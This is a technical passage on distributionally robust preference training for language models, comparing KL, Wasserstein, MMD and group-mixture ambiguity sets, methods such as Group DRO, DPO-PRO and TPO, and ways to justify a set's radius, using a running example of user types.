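Cheramin, Cheng and colleagues, in *Computationally Efficient Approximations for Distributionally Robust Optimization under Moment and Wasserstein Ambiguity*, suggest requiring a distribution to satisfy moment limits and lie within a Wasserstein radius of the data. In the example, with mean directness fixed at 0.35 and a radius of 0.1, the worst case moves 5% of users from B to C and another 5% from B to A. The bound is 0.225, lower than both the moment bound of 0.24 and the Wasserstein bound of 0.265. It falls to 0.215 as the radius shrinks to zero.

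This failure to converge is a serious fault when the data come from the people the assistant will serve, because the developer is discarding information about them. It matters much less when the assistant will serve a different country, because converging to the training population's distribution of preferences is then no advantage.

### Average rewards and disagreement

No published method of preference training seems to use a moment set directly. In their review of robust preference training, Sahu and Wells describe methods based on KL, Wasserstein and total variation. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* also concentrates on sets defined by a distance. But at least one Wasserstein method in effect uses a moment set.

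Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, suppose that each user has their own reward function $R$, so a population is a distribution $P$ over reward functions. The expected reward of a policy is

$$J_P(\pi)=\mathbb E_{x,\,y\sim\pi,\,R\sim P}\big[R(x,y)\big]=\mathbb E_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[\bar r_P(x,y)\big],\qquad \bar r_P(x,y)=\mathbb E_{R\sim P}\big[R(x,y)\big].$$

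The expected reward thus depends on the population only through the average reward it gives each answer. Wang and colleagues then identify the averages that a Wasserstein set allows. For a given prompt, each user's rewards for all possible answers form a vector, and the ground cost is the distance between two vectors. If the set has radius $\delta$, the allowed average vectors are exactly those within $\delta$ of the nominal average. The average cannot move further than the users' vectors move on average, and it can reach any point within $\delta$ because every user's vector can shift by the same amount. For this objective, the Wasserstein set is therefore equivalent to a set that limits only the mean, whether the training minimises worst-case loss or, as in their method, worst-case regret.

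Disagreement between users therefore has no effect on the objective. Suppose everyone in one population gives a tactful answer a reward of 0.6 and a blunt one 0.4. In another, 60% of users give the tactful answer 1 and the blunt one 0, and the other 40% do the reverse. The average rewards are the same, so every policy has the same expected reward in both populations. But a policy that always gives the tactful answer earns a reward of 0.6 from everyone in the first population and 0 from 40% of the second. Measured by the average total change in a user's two rewards, the populations are 0.96 apart. Even if a developer enlarged the radius enough for the set to include the divided population, the division itself would not make the worst case worse.

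DPO has a similar limitation because it pools judgments regardless of who made them. To protect the dissatisfied 40%, a developer needs an objective that treats users' outcomes separately, such as the average reward of the worst-served fifth of users. That average is 0.6 in the united population and 0 in the divided one. Computing it requires data that link each judgment to the person who made it.

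### Limiting many averages at once

Instead of a few averages, a set can limit the averages of a whole class $\mathcal F$ of *test functions*. The resulting distance is called an integral probability metric:

$$D_{\mathcal F}(Q,P_0)=\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\big|\mathbb E_Q[f]-\mathbb E_{P_0}[f]\big|.$$

Two of the earlier distances are special cases of this definition. The distance is total variation when there is one test function for every possible group of cases, recording whether a case belongs to that group. It is the order-1 Wasserstein distance when the test functions are all those whose values at any two cases differ by no more than the ground cost between them.

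*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) builds its test functions from a kernel $k(z,z')$, a measure of how similar two cases are. Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas (2025), in *Decision Making under Model Misspecification*, give its closed form:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(Q,P_0)=\mathbb E_{z,z'\sim Q}[k(z,z')]-2\,\mathbb E_{z\sim Q,\,z'\sim P_0}[k(z,z')]+\mathbb E_{z,z'\sim P_0}[k(z,z')].$$

If the kernel for the four types is the product $dd'$ of their directness values, MMD is the difference in average directness. The distance between the training population and a population of 82.5% type A and 17.5% type C is then zero. With the Gaussian kernel $e^{-(d-d')^2/2}$, MMD is zero only when the distributions are identical, and the distance between those two populations is 0.15. The deployment population's distance from the training population is 0.35, which is finite even though the deployment population includes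 type D. To choose a kernel, the developer still has to decide which cases are similar, as with a ground cost.

Dellaporta and colleagues illustrate the choice of distance with data from a normal distribution to which they added 20% outliers. In their KL version, the true distribution was further from the centre of the set than a wrong one with a higher mean (0.38 against 0.18), so any set large enough to contain the true distribution also contained the wrong one. In their MMD version, the true distribution was closer than the wrong one (0.55 against 0.65). However, they also centred the MMD set on a model less sensitive to outliers, so the change of distance may not fully explain the improvement.

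*Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes* (Fang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) takes its test functions from the decision problem. Its set contains the distributions under which no available decision's expected loss rises by more than $\epsilon$, with an added limit on extreme cases. Changes in the population that don't affect any decision's expected loss don't count toward $\epsilon$. If the first assistant and the compromise are the only options and $\epsilon=0.2$, the first assistant's bound is 0.415 and the compromise's is 0.4, so the developer ships the compromise. A developer choosing between a few finished models could apply this set directly. Applying it to language model training is much harder, because every possible setting of the model's parameters is an available decision.

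Fang and colleagues prove that accounting for sampling error requires an $\epsilon$ that shrinks at about $1/\sqrt n$, however many characteristics describe each case. For a new population, $\epsilon$ is the developer's assumption about how much worse any candidate could perform. In the example, the first assistant's loss rises by 0.225 at deployment, so a set with $\epsilon=0.2$ would not have contained the real users.

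## Sets built from groups of users, prompts and judgments

When an assistant launches in a new country, the mix of its users can change a lot even if each kind of user still wants the same things. A *group-mixture set* covers such changes. The developer sorts the training records into named groups, such as countries or professions, and the set contains every population that combines these groups in some proportion. Related sets allow only the prompts or only the judgments to change, and the most elaborate sets separately limit how much the groups, prompts and judgments can change.

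### The worst mixture is a single group

Let $P_g$ be the distribution of records from group $g$ and $L_g$ the policy's average loss on it. The set contains every mixture $\sum_g w_gP_g$ with non-negative weights that sum to one. The expected loss of a mixture is a weighted average of the $L_g$, which cannot exceed the largest of them, so

$$\max_w\sum_g w_gL_g=\max_g L_g.$$

In the four-type example, an unrestricted set over the three observed types gives a bound of 0.9, which is type C's loss. The compromise assistant has a loss of 0.4 for every type, so its bound is much lower and it is preferred. Type D cannot be a group because the developer has no records from it.

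The earlier examples also moved weight between types, because each type counted as one case. On real data, an f-divergence set reweights individual records. Suppose half of type C's records have a loss of 0.2 and half a loss of 1.6. An adversary who reweights records can add weight to only the high-loss half, which may consist mostly of careless judgments. An adversary who reweights groups must add weight to all of type C, whose average loss is 0.9. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, prefer group mixtures for this reason. They argue that a general divergence set can lead to models optimized for implausible populations, whereas group mixtures can move far from the training data but only in a few directions.

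Their algorithm, Group DRO, keeps a weight for each group. At each training step, it multiplies each group's weight by $e^{\eta L_g}$, where $\eta$ is a step size, then rescales the weights to sum to one and uses them to update the model. If types A, B and C start with equal weights and $\eta=1$, the first update changes their weights to 21.9%, 29.5% and 48.6%. A second update with the same losses gives 12.9%, 23.4% and 63.7%. Type C keeps gaining weight until the model serves it better or another group becomes worse off.

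Giving every group a fixed, equal weight is simpler than Group DRO but less reliable. On MultiNLI, a task in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, equal weights gave 64.8% accuracy in the worst group, compared with 66.4% for ordinary training and 77.7% for Group DRO.

### Group DRO for preferences

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply this algorithm to DPO. They correct for group size, so that a group with few comparisons is at no disadvantage. They also add a description of the group to each prompt, which lets the policy give different groups different answers. If the assistant in the running example knew each user's type, it could be blunt with the users who want that and tactful with the rest. The worst case then concerns groups whose preferences the model has learned badly, not groups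 that want incompatible answers. This approach requires the deployed assistant to know which group each user belongs to.

Ramesh and colleagues tested the approach with the language model Gemma-2B on opinion surveys from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with between 309 and 712 examples per country. The preferred answer to each question was the country's most popular option, and the rejected one was a random alternative. They used IPO, a variant of DPO with a squared loss. Over five training runs, the robust version had lower loss and higher accuracy in the worst-served country than ordinary IPO, and its losses were more even across countries. But this test treats each country as unanimous, so it leaves out the views of people who disagree with most of their compatriots.

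*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) keeps separate reward models instead. As *MPO* (2025) describes the method, it fits several reward models $r_1,\dots,r_K$, each for different preferences, and trains one policy for the reward model on which the policy does worst. Leaving aside the penalty for moving away from the reference model, the objective is

$$\max_\pi\ \min_k\ \mathbb E\big[r_k(x,y)\big].$$

The argument for using several reward models is based on an impossibility result for a single one. In the 70–30 split between tactful and blunt answers, for example, a single model cannot rank each answer above the other, so it must misrepresent at least one group.

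Both methods compare losses or rewards between groups, but Bradley–Terry uses only differences between scores. Adding 10 to all of one group's scores changes none of that group's predicted judgments, but it can change which group has the lowest reward. The developer therefore needs a common zero point, such as the reward of the reference model's answers.

DPO's loss has a natural scale, but it is high for any group whose members disagree. If a group splits 50–50 on every pair, no policy can bring its average loss below $\log 2\approx0.69$. The untrained reference model has a loss of exactly $\log 2$ on every comparison, so it already minimises the worst-group loss, and training on that objective need not fit the preferences of a second, unanimous group. Measuring each group's loss relative to its lowest achievable loss solves this problem, but the developer then has to estimate that minimum.

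### Uncertainty about users, or a duty to the worst-off

Ramesh and colleagues present their method as a way to treat groups equitably, and add in a footnote that it is equivalent to DRO over a set of group mixtures. Although the formula is the same, equity and robustness justify different limits on the group weights.

If a developer doesn't know who will use the assistant, the weights represent possible user shares, and evidence can limit them. If market research suggests that type C will make up at most 20% of users and type B at most 40%, the worst mixture is 40% type A, 40% type B and 20% type C. The first assistant's bound is then 0.38, slightly below the compromise's 0.4, so the developer should ship the first assistant. A bound of 0.9 would apply to a population of only type C users, which nobody expects.

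Another developer may know the shares exactly and believe that no group should get bad service just because it is small. The weights then express the strength of each group's claim and don't depend on market research. Type C's loss of 0.9 matters equally whether the group makes up 0.5% or 5% of users. The philosopher John Rawls connected the two concerns by asking which principles people would choose if they did not know their own place in society.

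Either developer might want something between the average and the worst group. One option is to fix a share $1-\lambda$ of the weight at the training proportions and let the rest go anywhere among the observed groups. The first assistant's bound is then

$$(1-\lambda)\times0.215+\lambda\times0.9=0.215+0.685\,\lambda,$$

and the compromise wins once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.27. For the uncertain developer, $\lambda$ is the largest fraction of users whose type is unpredictable, and a better forecast can reduce it. For the developer with a duty, $\lambda$ sets how much average performance to give up for the worst-off group, which is an ethical judgment. Ramesh and colleagues propose a trade-off parameter between average and worst-case performance but leave open how to set it.

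The developers would also disagree about what counts as a mistake. If the real users resemble the training population, their average loss is 0.185 higher with the compromise than with the first assistant. The uncertain developer would consider the compromise overcautious, while the other would accept the higher average loss in order to reduce type C's loss from 0.9 to 0.4.

Forecasts and duties also need different groups. Any grouping, even one found by an algorithm, can help with a forecast if the groups' shares change while preferences within each group stay stable. But developers owe duties to people, so a duty requires groups of people with a claim to good service, not clusters of similar texts.

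### Changing only the prompts or only the judgments

A developer who expects only one part of each record to change, such as the prompt, can use a much less pessimistic set. Suppose annotators split 70–30 on every pair and the policy predicts this split correctly. Each majority judgment then has a loss of 0.36 and each minority judgment a loss of 1.20, for an average of 0.61. An adversary who can choose the worst 30% of records takes only minority judgments, so the bound is 1.20. An adversary who can choose only the worst 30% of prompts must keep the 70–30 split on each one. Every prompt has the same average loss, so the bound is 0.61.

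Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, show that reweighting whole records gives a higher bound than reweighting prompts alone, unless the prompt fully determines the judgment. They consider this bound too pessimistic when high losses come from random noise. But if the 30% are a real minority, only the larger set protects them. The smaller set is also harder to use when each prompt has only one judgment, because the developer cannot observe a prompt's average loss. Duchi and colleagues therefore assume that similar prompts have similar average losses.

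In *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025) use total variation to try to guard against changes in prompts. When they optimise a policy against a reward model, the adversary can reweight only prompts, because the policy generates the answers. When they train the reward model or use DPO, however, the adversary reweights whole comparisons, including the judgments.

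Reward models based on Gemma-2B were trained on 400,000 comparisons and tested on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs with a known better answer. Average accuracy was 72.3% with ordinary training, 72.9% with an ambiguity set of radius 0.2 and 61.0% with a radius of 0.4. The 0.6-point gain at radius 0.2 is within the statistical uncertainty. At a radius of 1, accuracy fell to 46.4%, worse than guessing. A set that large lets the adversary put all the weight on the worst-fitted comparison in each batch, which is more likely than most to have a wrong label.

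Their robust DPO tolerated larger radii. On MT-Bench, which differs from the training data, accuracy rose from 61.1% to 64.4% at a radius of 0.4 and was still 62.5% at a radius of 1. But accuracy on data like the training data also rose, from 60.9% to 64.5% at a radius of 1, so at least part of the benefit does not depend on a change of prompts.

Kim and colleagues take the opposite approach with DPO-PRO, which keeps the prompts and answers fixed and lets only the judgments vary. They argue that more data will reduce uncertainty about prompts and answers, because developers control how these are collected, but that judgments will stay uncertain however many are collected, because they are subjective, inconsistent and change over time.

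More data from current users cannot show what prompts new users will write or what judgments they will make. The argument is therefore a good reason to include judgments in the set, but not to leave prompts out.

Let $q$ be the share of annotators who prefer the first answer in a pair. DPO-PRO allows any share $p$ that satisfies

$$\frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)}\le\rho,$$

which is a chi-square set for a single judgment. If the policy favours the first answer, the worst share is $q-\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$, or zero if that is negative. With $q=0.7$ and $\rho=0.1$, the worst share is 0.555, and the best score gap between the answers falls from 0.85 to 0.22. Once the radius reaches 0.19, the set includes an even split, and the best policy has no preference. The set must have a radius of at least 0.76 to include a population in which 70% prefer the *other* answer. A developer who wants protection against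 that reversal therefore gets a policy that learns nothing from this pair.

When annotators are unanimous, $q(1-q)$ is zero and the set allows no change. A pair with only one judgment always looks unanimous, so DPO-PRO is the same as DPO on such data. Kim and colleagues suggest treating a recorded judgment as slightly less than certain, or taking $q$ from a language model judge, though the judge's confidence may not match the proportion of people who would agree.

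*Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) also changes only the judgments, but it treats all the answers to a prompt together. It does not assume that each answer has a score, so its method can handle cycles, in which most people prefer tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea. The method looks for the policy with the highest win rate against the strongest competing policy, under the worst preferences in a KL set.

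All the pairs for a prompt share one budget. Turning a 53–47 majority into an even split uses 0.0018 of the budget, and doing the same to a 70–30 majority uses 0.087. A budget of 0.1 can therefore even out dozens of 53–47 majorities but only one 70–30 majority. This suits the method's aim of not relying on majorities so narrow that they may be noise.

In a test on 60 artificial prompts, the robust policies beat a non-robust baseline on every prompt when the worst case had the same radius as in training. But the policy trained at a radius of 0.4 did worse than the baseline on average when the worst-case radius was 0.1, and it beat the baseline on none of the prompts when that radius was 0.05. Ahmed and colleagues also simulated three groups of annotators with different tastes in film reviews and tested mixtures near an equal split. Raising the training radius from 0.01 to 0.15 reduced the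 share of mixtures on which the robust policy did better from 98.6% to 93.4%.

### Three radii in one set

In TPO, Jian and Yang let the group shares move a limited total variation distance from the training shares. Within each group, the distribution of prompts may move a limited Wasserstein distance, measured on their embeddings. On every pair, people may reverse at most a fraction $\rho$ of the recorded judgments. Because these limits are separate, the adversary finds the worst judgments for each pair, then the worst prompts for each group, and finally the worst group shares.

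The worst judgments have an exact formula. Let $M$ be the policy's score gap in favour of the recorded answer. As with the Wasserstein sets, reversing a judgment adds $M$ to its loss, so the adversary reverses as many as possible when $M$ is positive and none when it is negative. The worst-case loss is

$$\log(1+e^{-M})+\rho\,\max(M,0).$$

For positive $M$, the derivative is $\rho-1/(1+e^M)$. Setting it to zero gives $e^M=(1-\rho)/\rho$, so the best gap is

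$$M^*=\log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}\qquad\text{for }0<\rho<\tfrac12.$$

The best gap is 2.2 at $\rho=0.1$ and 4.6 at $\rho=0.01$. At that gap, the policy gives the recorded judgment a probability of $1-\rho$. When $\rho=0$, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, as in DPO, and when $\rho\ge\tfrac12$, the best gap is zero. Unlike DPO-PRO, TPO therefore restrains the policy even on pairs with a single judgment when $\rho>0$.

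The formula also shows how TPO differs from rDPO, which corrects for wrong labels. When the gap is positive, TPO's loss equals $(1-\rho)\,\ell^{+}+\rho\,\ell^{-}$, where $\ell^{+}$ is the loss for the recorded judgment and $\ell^{-}$ the loss for its opposite. Apart from a constant factor, rDPO's loss has the same two terms but subtracts the second. rDPO therefore pushes the policy harder toward the recorded judgments, while TPO limits how far the policy follows them.

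The drawback of separate limits is that they allow every bad change to happen at once. In the four-type example, suppose the group limit lets 10% of users move from type A to type C, which raises the first assistant's loss from 0.215 to 0.295. Suppose also that changes in prompts and in judgments can each add 0.05 to every group's loss. The bound is then 0.395, although no single change could raise the loss above 0.295.

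If each change independently had a 10% chance of exceeding its limit, all three would stay within their limits in only $0.9^3\approx73\%$ of launches, so the deployment distribution would lie outside the set in more than a quarter of them. All three would exceed their limits together in only one launch in a thousand, but this combined worst case is more plausible when the changes are not independent, and real changes are unlikely to be. A launch in a new country, for example, brings different users, topics and judgments at once.

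The judgment limit works the same way across pairs, because people may change their minds about every pair at once. Ahmed and colleagues' shared budget forces a choice between pairs but makes the exact worst case much harder to compute.

### How TPO performed

Jian and Yang tested TPO on an artificial task like Xu and colleagues' experiment on fear and anger. A clustering algorithm sorted the records into six groups by their embeddings. In training, the groups had shares of 40%, 25%, 15%, 10%, 7% and 3%, and the scorer gave 80% of its weight to fear and 20% to anger. In the hardest test, the groups had equal shares, synonyms replaced at most one word per prompt, and the scorer gave 80% of its weight to anger. The table shows how often each policy ranked a pair of answers correctly in that test, averaged over three training runs.

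| Method | Qwen2.5-0.5B, average | Qwen2.5-0.5B, worst group | LLaMA-3.2-1B, average | LLaMA-3.2-1B, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 82.6% | 76.4% | 87.4% | 82.6% |
| Dr. DPO | 81.3% | 75.2% | 85.5% | 79.1% |
| WDPO | 84.2% | 78.8% | 86.7% | 81.2% |
| TPO, groups only | 82.1% | 76.1% | 87.5% | 82.9% |
| TPO, prompts only | 84.4% | 79.7% | 87.6% | 82.0% |
| TPO, judgments only | 83.2% | 76.1% | 87.9% | 82.6% |
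| TPO, all three | 85.3% | 79.9% | 88.3% | 83.2% |

TPO scores highest in every column, but some of its leads are small. On Qwen, its worst-group accuracy is 1.2 points above that of WDPO, which uses a single Wasserstein set, but TPO's results vary by 1.8 points between runs. WDPO beats DPO on Qwen but falls below it on LLaMA, so a single set over the whole record is not reliably better than no set. With 3-billion-parameter models, worst-group accuracy was 72.0% for DPO and 73.3% for TPO on Qwen, and 80.8% for DPO and 84.7% for TPO on LLaMA.

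A limit did not always help much, or help most, against the kind of change it covers. When only the group shares changed, the group limit alone gave a worst-group accuracy of 76.8% on Qwen, against 76.2% for DPO, and both scored 83.4% on LLaMA. When only the judgments changed, the judgment limit alone gave 80.0% on Qwen, while the prompt limit alone gave 83.0%.

The prompt limit may simply improve training in general. Even with no shift, TPO raised worst-group accuracy on Qwen from 77.8% to 85.1%. When all three changes occurred together, TPO was still more accurate than DPO, but its accuracy fell by 5.2 points, compared with 1.4 for DPO.

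The experiment does not test the worst-case bound either. The test population had equal group shares, which are at a total variation distance of 0.317 from the training shares. The largest group radius Jian and Yang tried was 0.2, so the test population lay outside the set. They chose the radii by average accuracy on unshifted validation data, which gives no information about how large a shift to expect.

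### Drawing the groups and learning from small ones

The choice of groups can matter more than the choice of radius. If the developer merges types B and C, the bound over all mixtures falls from 0.9 to 0.48, the combined loss of the merged group. If the assistant then serves a population of 30% type A, 20% type B and 50% type C, its loss is 0.56, which exceeds the bound because the mix of B and C within the merged group has changed. Finer groups avoid this but make the bound more sensitive to individual records. With a separate group for every record, the worst case is the single worst-fitted record, which may be a misclick.

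Developers often lack group labels. Duchi and colleagues note that privacy concerns can prevent organisations from recording demographic information, and that US law mostly forbids lenders from asking loan applicants about race. A developer can infer groups from text, as Jian and Yang did, but people who write similar prompts may want different answers. Duchi and colleagues' set, like the CVaR set, needs no group labels, but it also includes many collections of prompts that don't correspond to any real community.

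Small groups are the hardest to learn about. In a dataset of 1,000 records, type C supplies 50. If the losses within each type have a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of type C's average loss is 0.07, compared with 0.02 for type A. Among many small groups, one may look worst only because its sample was unlucky.

Overfitting adds to the problem. Sagawa and colleagues trained image models to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The smallest group, waterbirds shown against land, had 56 of the 4,795 training images. With standard settings, models trained with either ordinary training or Group DRO classified every training image correctly, but their accuracy on new images from the worst group was only 60.0% with ordinary training and 76.9% with Group DRO. A strong penalty on large parameters stopped the models from fitting the training data perfectly. It raised worst-group accuracy to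 84.6% with Group DRO but lowered it to 21.3% with ordinary training.

Even with this penalty, Group DRO's accuracy in the smallest group was 15.4 points lower on new images than on training images, compared with 1.0 point in the largest group. To compensate, Sagawa and colleagues added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's training loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a tuned constant. Worst-group accuracy rose to 90.5%, and average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

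Preference training has the same weakness. Jian and Yang's error bound for TPO shrinks about as slowly as Xu and colleagues' bounds for WDPO and KLDPO, but it depends on the number of comparisons from the smallest group rather than the size of the whole dataset.

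## What justifies the size of the set

More data from a small group makes it easier to learn what that group wants, but it doesn't make the group more representative of the people who will use the assistant. The radius of an ambiguity set can be chosen to cover sampling error or a change of population, and a developer can't use evidence about the size of one to estimate the other.

### Sampling error and population change

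Suppose a developer draws $n$ users at random from a source population made up of types A, B and C. The shares in the sample will differ slightly from those in the source. By a standard result in statistics, $2n$ times the KL divergence between them roughly follows a chi-square distribution, with one fewer degree of freedom than there are types. With three types, the divergence is below $3/n$ in 95% of samples. A KL set with that radius therefore contains the source population with 95% confidence. If the sample shares are 70%, 25% and 5%, the first assistant's bound falls as the sample grows:

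| Users sampled | KL radius | Worst-case bound | Loss at deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.269 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 0.231 | 0.44 |
| 100,000 | 0.00003 | 0.217 | 0.44 |

The confidence guarantee holds only for the population that supplied the data. More data shrinks the set around that population instead of the deployment population, so the gap between the bound and the deployment loss grows from 0.17 to 0.22.

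How fast a valid radius shrinks as data grows depends on the kind of set. The KL radius shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, but the bound's margin above the nominal loss grows with the square root of the radius, so four times as much data only halves the margin. This calculation holds only when there are far more users than types. When nearly every record is unique, no KL set around the sample contains the source distribution, although such a set can still give a valid confidence limit on the loss. A chi-square radius of $2.7/n$ adds 1.64 standard errors to the mean loss, which is the usual 95% upper limit for one policy chosen in advance.

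Wasserstein radii can shrink much more slowly. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the classical guarantee requires a radius proportional to $n^{-1/\max(2,d)}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions of each record. With ten dimensions, halving the radius takes 1,024 times as much data, and text embeddings usually have hundreds of dimensions. The radius must be this large because the classical guarantee requires the set to contain the entire source distribution. Later results show that a radius proportional to $1/\sqrt n$ is enough for linear models. Another approach gets the same rate by requiring only that the set contain some distribution with the same best parameters as the source.

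All these radii shrink to zero as the sample grows. Li and colleagues point out that DRO therefore protects against overfitting rather than against a substantial change in the population.

### A penalty instead of a limit

Economists faced a similar problem when they modelled investors who distrust their own forecasts. In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler showed that a person whose choices satisfy certain axioms acts as if they had a set of probability distributions and chose the plan with the highest minimum expected utility over that set. This rule, called *maxmin expected utility*, is the same as DRO if loss is the negative of utility. The axioms imply that such a set exists, but not which distributions belong in it.

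Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed an alternative that replaces the hard limit with a penalty. Under these *multiplier preferences*, a policy's score is

$$\max_Q\Big\{L_Q(\theta)-\tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P_0)\Big\}=\tau\log\sum_i p_i\,e^{\ell_i/\tau},$$

where $\tau$ is the price per unit of divergence from the earlier KL calculation. With $\tau=0.5$, the first assistant scores 0.269 and the compromise 0.4, so the developer ships the first. The formula also guarantees that the first assistant's loss in any population $Q$ is at most $0.269+0.5\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P_0)$. This guarantee weakens gradually with distance instead of ending at a boundary. It says nothing about populations that include type D, because their divergence is infinite.

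KLDPO fixes $\tau$ rather than the radius, so in effect it uses multiplier preferences. The same $\tau$ implies a different radius for each policy. The radius is 0.138 for the first assistant but zero for the compromise, because reweighting equal losses cannot raise their average. Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003), in *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, similarly found that with the penalty held fixed, the worst case was easier to tell from the original model when economic growth was persistent. They concluded that someone using the penalty for robustness should adjust it to each setting, which is a reason not to reuse a value of $\tau$ across preference datasets.

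### Structured and unstructured models

A developer may have several specific forecasts of who will use the assistant and still suspect that all of them are wrong. Hansen and Sargent (2022), in *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification*, separate doubt about which forecast is right from doubt about whether any of them is. A *structured model* has few parameters and a substantive reason behind it. An *unstructured model* only has to be statistically close to a structured one. Hansen and Sargent penalize each model by its statistical distance from the nearest structured model, so structured models carry no penalty.

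Suppose a market forecast for a new country gives shares of 50% for type A, 30% for B and 20% for C. The first assistant's loss would be 0.35 under this forecast. A developer who considers only the training population and the forecast would ship the first assistant, because the compromise has a loss of 0.4. Now suppose the developer also allows penalised departures from both, with $\tau=0.5$. The first assistant then scores 0.269 around the training population and 0.456 around the forecast. The developer uses the higher score, which exceeds 0.4, and so ships the compromise. The forecast supplies information about the new country, and the penalty allows for errors in the forecast.

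In *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*, Hansen and Sargent distinguish ambiguity, which is doubt about the probabilities to assign to different models, from misspecification, which is doubt about each model's own predictions. With preference data, a developer might not know each group's share, or might distrust the records of what each group wants. A group-mixture set addresses only uncertainty about the shares.

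### Populations that the data cannot rule out

Anderson and colleagues asked how much doubt an investor could reasonably have after seeing a finite amount of data. They admitted only models that would be hard to distinguish from the nominal one with a statistical test, and they measured this difficulty by the *detection-error probability*.

The test starts by treating two populations, $P_0$ and $Q$, as equally likely. An analyst observes $n$ users and computes the likelihood ratio $\Lambda$, which is the probability of those observations under $Q$ divided by their probability under $P_0$. The analyst chooses $Q$ if $\Lambda$ is above 1 and $P_0$ otherwise. The average of the two error probabilities is

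$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{P_0}\big[\min(\Lambda,1)\big]\;\le\;\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{P_0}\big[\sqrt{\Lambda}\,\big]=\tfrac12\Big(\sum_i\sqrt{p_iq_i}\Big)^{n}.$$

The inequality holds because the smaller of $\Lambda$ and 1 is at most $\sqrt\Lambda$. The final step assumes the users are independent, so each one contributes the same factor.

For the KL worst case of radius 0.138, with shares of about 50%, 32% and 18%, the sum is 0.96977. The error is then at most about 37% with ten users of known type, and at most $\tfrac12\times0.96977^{100}\approx2.3\%$ with 100. A developer who identified the types of 100 users and found the same shares as in training could therefore rule out this population as their source with little risk of error.

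The true error may be well below the limit. In one of Anderson and colleagues' examples, with 200 quarters of data, the limit was 18.4% and the actual error was 7.9%. A developer who relies on the limit will therefore include in the set some populations that the data could rule out. Anderson and colleagues also say their test is too simple in some ways, because it compares only two models, treats both errors as equally bad and requires a decision after a fixed amount of data.

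For small shifts, the limit is roughly $\tfrac12e^{-n\rho/4}$, where $\rho$ is the KL divergence. If the set admits only populations for which this limit is at least 10%, its radius is about $6.4/n$. The radius for sampling error also shrinks as $1/n$, so the detection rule has the same weakness when the users change.

The rule makes good sense for an investor who believes that the economy that produced the past data will also produce the future data. If the past data are clearly inconsistent with a model, the investor has little reason to fear it. The same reasoning applies to an assistant whose users stay the same.

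*Quantifying Ambiguity Bounds Through Hypothetical Statistical Testing* bases the radius on a hypothetical future test. The set includes the alternatives that this test could not reliably distinguish from the baseline. Balter and Pelsser (2018), in *Sets of Indistinguishable Models*, use the likelihood-ratio test because it is the most powerful test between two fully specified models. A developer who plans to survey 100 users soon after launch could reason similarly. The survey would reveal a large shift and the developer could then change the assistant, so the policy has to withstand only the shifts that the survey would miss. At the 10% threshold, that means a KL radius of about 0.064. This argument works only if the survey measures what users want, the developer can respond quickly, and the harm done in the meantime is tolerable.

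The argument against the detection rule is that the assistant may have to serve a population that is obviously different from the old one. In the example, 20 users are enough to distinguish the deployment population from the training population with an error of at most 6.5%. With 100 users, the error is at most about 0.002%, and a single type D user would distinguish the two with certainty. The rule would therefore exclude the population that the assistant is about to serve.

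When a developer launches in a new country, this objection is decisive if the set is centred on the old users. The rule is more useful if the set is centred on a forecast for the new country and $n$ is the number of people surveyed there. The radius then reflects how much the developer knows about the new users.

### Good's test

In 1952 the statistician I. J. Good proposed a different check on worst-case reasoning. As Hansen and Sargent quote him, a minimax solution makes sense exactly when one finds "the least favorable initial distribution" believable. A robust policy is often also the policy that would be best if the least favourable population in the set were known to be the true one. A developer who ships the robust policy then acts as if that population were the true one, and should be able to believe that it might be.

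Some of the worst cases found earlier for the first assistant are much more believable than others. The KL set of radius 0.138 gives 50% type A, 32% type B and 18% type C, which looks like a real population with a stronger preference for directness. The Wasserstein set of radius 0.3 gives 67.5% type A, 32.5% type C and no type B. It is hard to think of a country where everyone wants either no directness or a lot of it. At a KL radius of 3, every user is type C, which no developer would expect.

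A developer can also use Good's test without choosing a radius first. The compromise is the better choice in any population where the first assistant's loss is above 0.4. The nearest population at that threshold, with a KL divergence of 0.28, has 42% type A, 33% type B and 25% type C. The developer can then ask whether such a population is plausible. It might be for a launch in a country where surveys show much more demand for blunt answers, but a fivefold rise in type C is very unlikely among the same users a month later.

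On real preference data, the worst case is a list of weights on many thousands of comparisons. A developer can read the most heavily weighted comparisons and look for a recognisable group of people behind them. If most are misclicks, or near-identical prompts that happen to have high losses, the worst case fails the test. The policy may still be sound, since Das and colleagues showed with the newsvendor problem that an unrealistic worst case can lead to a sensible decision, but the developer needs some other reason to trust it.

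Some sets are likely to fail because of how they are built. Hansen and Sargent discuss a method by the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider to ensure that a plan chosen today will still look best tomorrow. The method permits every combination of the probabilities allowed at each step, including combinations found in none of the original models. The worst case may then be a distribution that the decision maker never thought possible. TPO's separate limits can have a similar effect, since each change may be believable on its own when the combination is not.

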